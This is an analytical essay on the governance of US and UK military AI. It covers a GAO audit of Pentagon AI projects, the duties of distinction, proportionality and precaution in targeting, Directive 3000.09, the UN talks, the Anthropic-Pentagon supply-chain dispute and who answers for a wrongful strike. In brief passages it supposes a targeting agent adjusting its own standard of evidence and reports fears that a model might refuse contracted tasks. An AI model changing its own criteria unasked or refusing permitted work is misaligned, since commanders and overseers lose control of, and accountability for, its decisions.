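On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a rare look at what US project teams do in practice. It surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

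- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 memo that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first answer may be good news, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. The other four teams might have safer projects or might not have looked as hard. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, since an agent's behaviour can change in service and monitoring may be the only way to notice. But some projects were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled this. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which the review's director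 described as guidance rather than binding rules.

The survey shows that these gaps exist in some of the Pentagon's more than 300 projects, but not how common they are. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected uses, which were not drawn at random. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects, or roughly 20 to 195 of them. The officials were also describing their own work, and the published answers don't show how serious the six risks were.

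The auditors' findings about the central office don't depend on the sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A council through which parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those parts told the auditors they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

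Defense Secretary Hegseth said in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The auditors argued that responsible practices would help the department adopt AI faster. They recommended that it deal with the staff shortage and give the council a written charter. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October.

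## What do law and policy require, and who is responsible?

Unlike the responsible-AI tenets that some Pentagon teams neglected, which are only guidance, the law of targeting is binding. It applies to a strike whether a person or a program found the target. Under this law, a force must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

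### Three duties in every attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. Britain and Ukraine have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't, but the duties in their basic form are also part of customary law, which binds every state.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may target a missile launcher, but not a truck carrying drainpipe or the farmhouse beside it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

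Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no ratio. Two expected civilian deaths might be acceptable if the target is a missile launcher about to fire at a city, and excessive if the launcher has run out of missiles and is driving away from the front.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians where possible. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. In the launcher case, precaution could mean waiting until the truck is back on the open road. The protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it applies to the staff who prepare a strike as well as the officer who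 orders it.

Whether a mistaken strike breaches the law depends on what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. If drone video, a radio intercept and a recent satellite image all indicated a launcher, hitting a truck full of drainpipe could still be lawful. If the officer had live drone video and didn't look at it, the strike probably breached the duty of precaution, even though nobody meant to hit a civilian truck. When software misidentifies a target, the legal argument will therefore usually be about precaution.

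### Must a person make the judgment?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that software can inform, but not replace, the judgments those laws require. One reason is that the law imposes its duties on people. Another is that the judgments depend on context. For example, the military advantage of destroying one launcher depends on the commander's plan and on what happened an hour ago, but the software can at best use a value that someone entered for that advantage.

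The ICRC also warns, according to a news article, that autonomous weapons make the law harder to follow because their effects are hard to foresee and limit. Users who don't know what a weapon will hit, or when, can't properly judge the harm it will do. The other two reasons apply in full to decision support software, but this one has less force there because an officer normally sees the proposed target before the strike.

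On the opposing view, the law sets standards of care and limits on harm, regardless of who or what does the computing. Like the ICRC, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the duties on persons, not weapons, but it concludes that a weapon may make factual determinations, such as whether an object matches a target, as long as a person uses the weapon lawfully. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service adds that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

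Both sides accept that people hold the duties, but they disagree about whether a person can meet those duties by approving a tool for a certain kind of use or must judge each attack separately.

Suppose software misidentifies 2 per cent of targets and the staff it replaces misidentified 5 per cent. Over 1,000 targets, a commander who insists on the old method in the name of human judgment accepts 50 wrong strikes instead of 20, which is a strong argument for using the software. But commanders have a duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, and being more accurate than the old method doesn't excuse skipping an easy check. A commander who has the better software, 20 minutes and a drone overhead still has to check the target with the drone. A ship's crew with 25 seconds before a missile arrives may be unable to check anything further, and for them, approving the tool in advance may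 be all the law can reasonably demand.

Proportionality judgments are harder to delegate to a machine. A program can estimate how many people will die, and may do it better than a tired analyst, but no one can measure whether that number is excessive and use the result to test the program. The case for delegating decisions to machines is therefore more convincing for identifying targets than for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

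### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

US policy does not commit to any one of these positions. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. Judgment here means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A captain who switches on a defensive gun for an hour in a particular stretch of sea has exercised judgment in this sense, even if the captain does not select the individual targets.

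The directive contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. This claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention.

It does require a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. The weapon's display must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot officer who fired a missile in 2003 when he meant only to prepare the launchers needed that information. Testers must evaluate a weapon again if its operating state changes, for instance because its software has learned from new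 data.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or very large;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
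- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that aim at equipment, so a supervised gun that selects people as targets needs the senior review. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the Pentagon now has to notify Congress of any waiver.

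The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. If an autonomous jammer blocked the launcher's radio, the directive would cover the jammer but exempt it from senior review. If an AI agent disabled the same radio through a cyberattack, the directive would not apply. It also would not apply to most of the software that builds target lists, such as the single-nomination agent.

### An update without a public text

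On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version had been published by early December, so the 2023 text was still the public rule. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

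The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment. Its paragraph on accountability holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and other American civil liberties, but doesn't mention civilians near a target. Elsewhere, however, it requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws, which include the law of war.

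Plans for using autonomous weapons have firmer dates than the revised rules for approving them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its organisers were due to send implementation guidance to the forces by 4 December 2026. Staff may therefore start planning how to use these weapons before they know the revised rules.

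The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV. The new version isn't classified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition. A new chapter on the future discusses AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

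The same document warns forces "to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says relying on AI alone poses a serious moral and legal dilemma that calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm. The chapter on the future is a forecast, and doctrine can't remove a requirement in the directive. But doctrine shapes how staffs train and what they ask suppliers to build, so the forecast could help bring about what it describes.

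Whatever tool a staff uses, the doctrine holds that commanders are responsible for following the law of war and for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, all three of which targeting software now proposes.

Congress may set its own standard. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The planning rule would extend the directive's standard from weapons to the software that helps to prepare a strike. But the bill doesn't define that judgment either, so an officer who approved a target in four seconds might satisfy it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official and ran the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, thinks Congress could make a difference with legislation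 that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force.

### The British standard

The British Ministry of Defence uses a similar adjective, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2022 it explained that this could mean live supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode could therefore meet both the British and the American requirements. But Britain goes further by calling weapons without such involvement unacceptable, whereas American officials stress that US policy prohibits no category of autonomous weapon.

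In June 2026, Semafor reported that officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, though ministers had not decided to do so. If they did, an officer could still be "involved" by approving a search area and a type of vehicle, then leaving software to find the specific vehicle.

As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. If it is, the Digital Targeting Web's ranking software would need a legal review.

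### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 with elements for a possible agreement. The report left open whether the agreement would be binding.

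Governments read those elements differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty. If other governments share that reading, governments may agree on the wording but disagree about what it requires.

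The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the result. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October.

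A majority in the General Assembly could start treaty talks elsewhere, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty wouldn't bind states that stayed out, which would probably include the main producers.

Most decision support software falls outside the talks. The expert group's working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and supporting technology that finds, chooses and attacks a target on its own. This description would probably cover the earlier agent with a veto window, if its software and the armed aircraft count as one system. It wouldn't cover the single-nomination agent or Maven, going by public descriptions of how forces use Maven.

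In a working paper for the group's August session, ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition in the draft report. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. Even that ban wouldn't cover software like Lavender, which Israeli officers said ranked people as suspected militants for an officer to approve. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, covers more than weapons but isn't binding. For decision support, the main binding rules are still the ordinary duties of the people who plan and order attacks.

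### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can try to set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work.

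Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the company's exceptions covered broad areas of use. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access and feared that the company might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Both concerns are reasonable, since a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse an order during a battle.

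Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so existing policy wouldn't have settled the matter. The memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that US forces depend on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds that eight AI companies had agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Having several suppliers gives any one of them less power to insist on limits.

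A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A judge in California had struck down a parallel label under a different law in August. Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the label was retaliation for its public statements and that the judges had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover every contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 20 November, Morse expected that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive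 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who answers for one wrongful strike?

Suppose the truck beside the farmhouse was carrying drainpipe, and the strike killed its driver and a family of four. An AI agent had wrongly attached a military radio signal to the truck. Months earlier, staff had lowered the detection threshold so that fewer launchers would escape detection. The approving officer spent 30 seconds on the nomination because the commander wanted hundreds of targets a day.

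| Who | What would put them at fault | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Having the time and the drone video to check, and not checking | Discipline; a criminal trial if the officer knew the truck was civilian |
| Commander | Keeping up the pace after learning that reviewers were missing mistakes | Discipline or loss of command; prosecution in the worst cases |
| Staff who set the threshold | Ignoring tests in which it flagged farm vehicles | Discipline, if anyone traces the error to them |
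| Developer | Hiding a known fault or breaking the contract's terms | Loss of the contract; lawsuits rarely succeed |
| State | A breach of the law by its armed forces, whoever was at fault | A duty to make reparation |

Criminal law reaches few of these people. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who honestly believed the truck was a launcher had no such intention, even if the check was careless. Some tribunals have also convicted people for recklessness. A force can punish ordinary negligence under its own disciplinary code, but it is then judging its own members.

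Developers have strong legal protection, at least in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued both the United States and the companies that built Aegis. An appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992 because US law shields combat activities from such suits. The new rules on suppliers also weaken the moral case for blaming the developer. If the Pentagon insists that a company can't restrict or switch off its model, the Pentagon takes on more responsibility for how forces use the model.

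The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish, because international law doesn't require an individual culprit, but it is hard to enforce. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown of Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think an autonomous machine can cause a death for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument about weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers couldn't foresee what a learning system would do, that the commander couldn't control it once it was running, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. The argument applies better to Davidovic's agents than to Patriot, because an agent may adjust its own standard of evidence, in which case no person chose the standard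 it used.

Armed forces usually reply that command responsibility already covers delegation. A commander answers for a lieutenant's decisions without controlling the lieutenant's thoughts, and can answer for an agent's decisions in the same way. This is persuasive as a rule about who must investigate, explain and correct a mistake, and the 2026 targeting doctrine adopts it.

In criminal law, command responsibility makes a commander guilty if subordinates committed war crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply if a software agent made the only serious mistake. A prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own decision to use the agent in that place and at that pace. The case could succeed if the commander knew that the agent often mistook farm trucks for launchers and used it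 anyway, but it would fail if nobody had measured the agent's error rate.

A gap can also open without any learning machine. Suppose five people each accept a 1 per cent risk of causing a wrong strike, and each of those risks is reasonable by itself. The chance that at least one of them causes a mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$$

or about 49 wrong strikes in every 1,000. No single person was careless, but the total might be unacceptable. Only someone who sees the whole process can be responsible for that total, and in practice that means the commander who accepts it. The reply about command responsibility works best when a force gives the commander that figure and the power to slow down or stop.

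One worry is that the last person to act will be blamed too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Past cases only partly support this worry. After a Patriot missile killed an F/A-18 pilot in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had directed the engagement. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed an officer who had helped to identify the target and reprimanded six others, so the blame went to the people who had nominated the building and not to the bomber's crew. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody. These few cases suggest that the danger of nobody being held responsible is at least as real as the danger of blaming the wrong person.

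A force could reduce both dangers by naming, before operations begin, who is responsible for each threshold, each ranking rule and the number of targets a reviewer must handle. After the strike on the drainpipe truck, investigators could then question those people about their choices, as well as the officer about the 30 seconds. If the officer had time to open the drone video but ignored it, much of the fault is the officer's, but if opening it took two minutes, whoever set the pace bears more of the fault.
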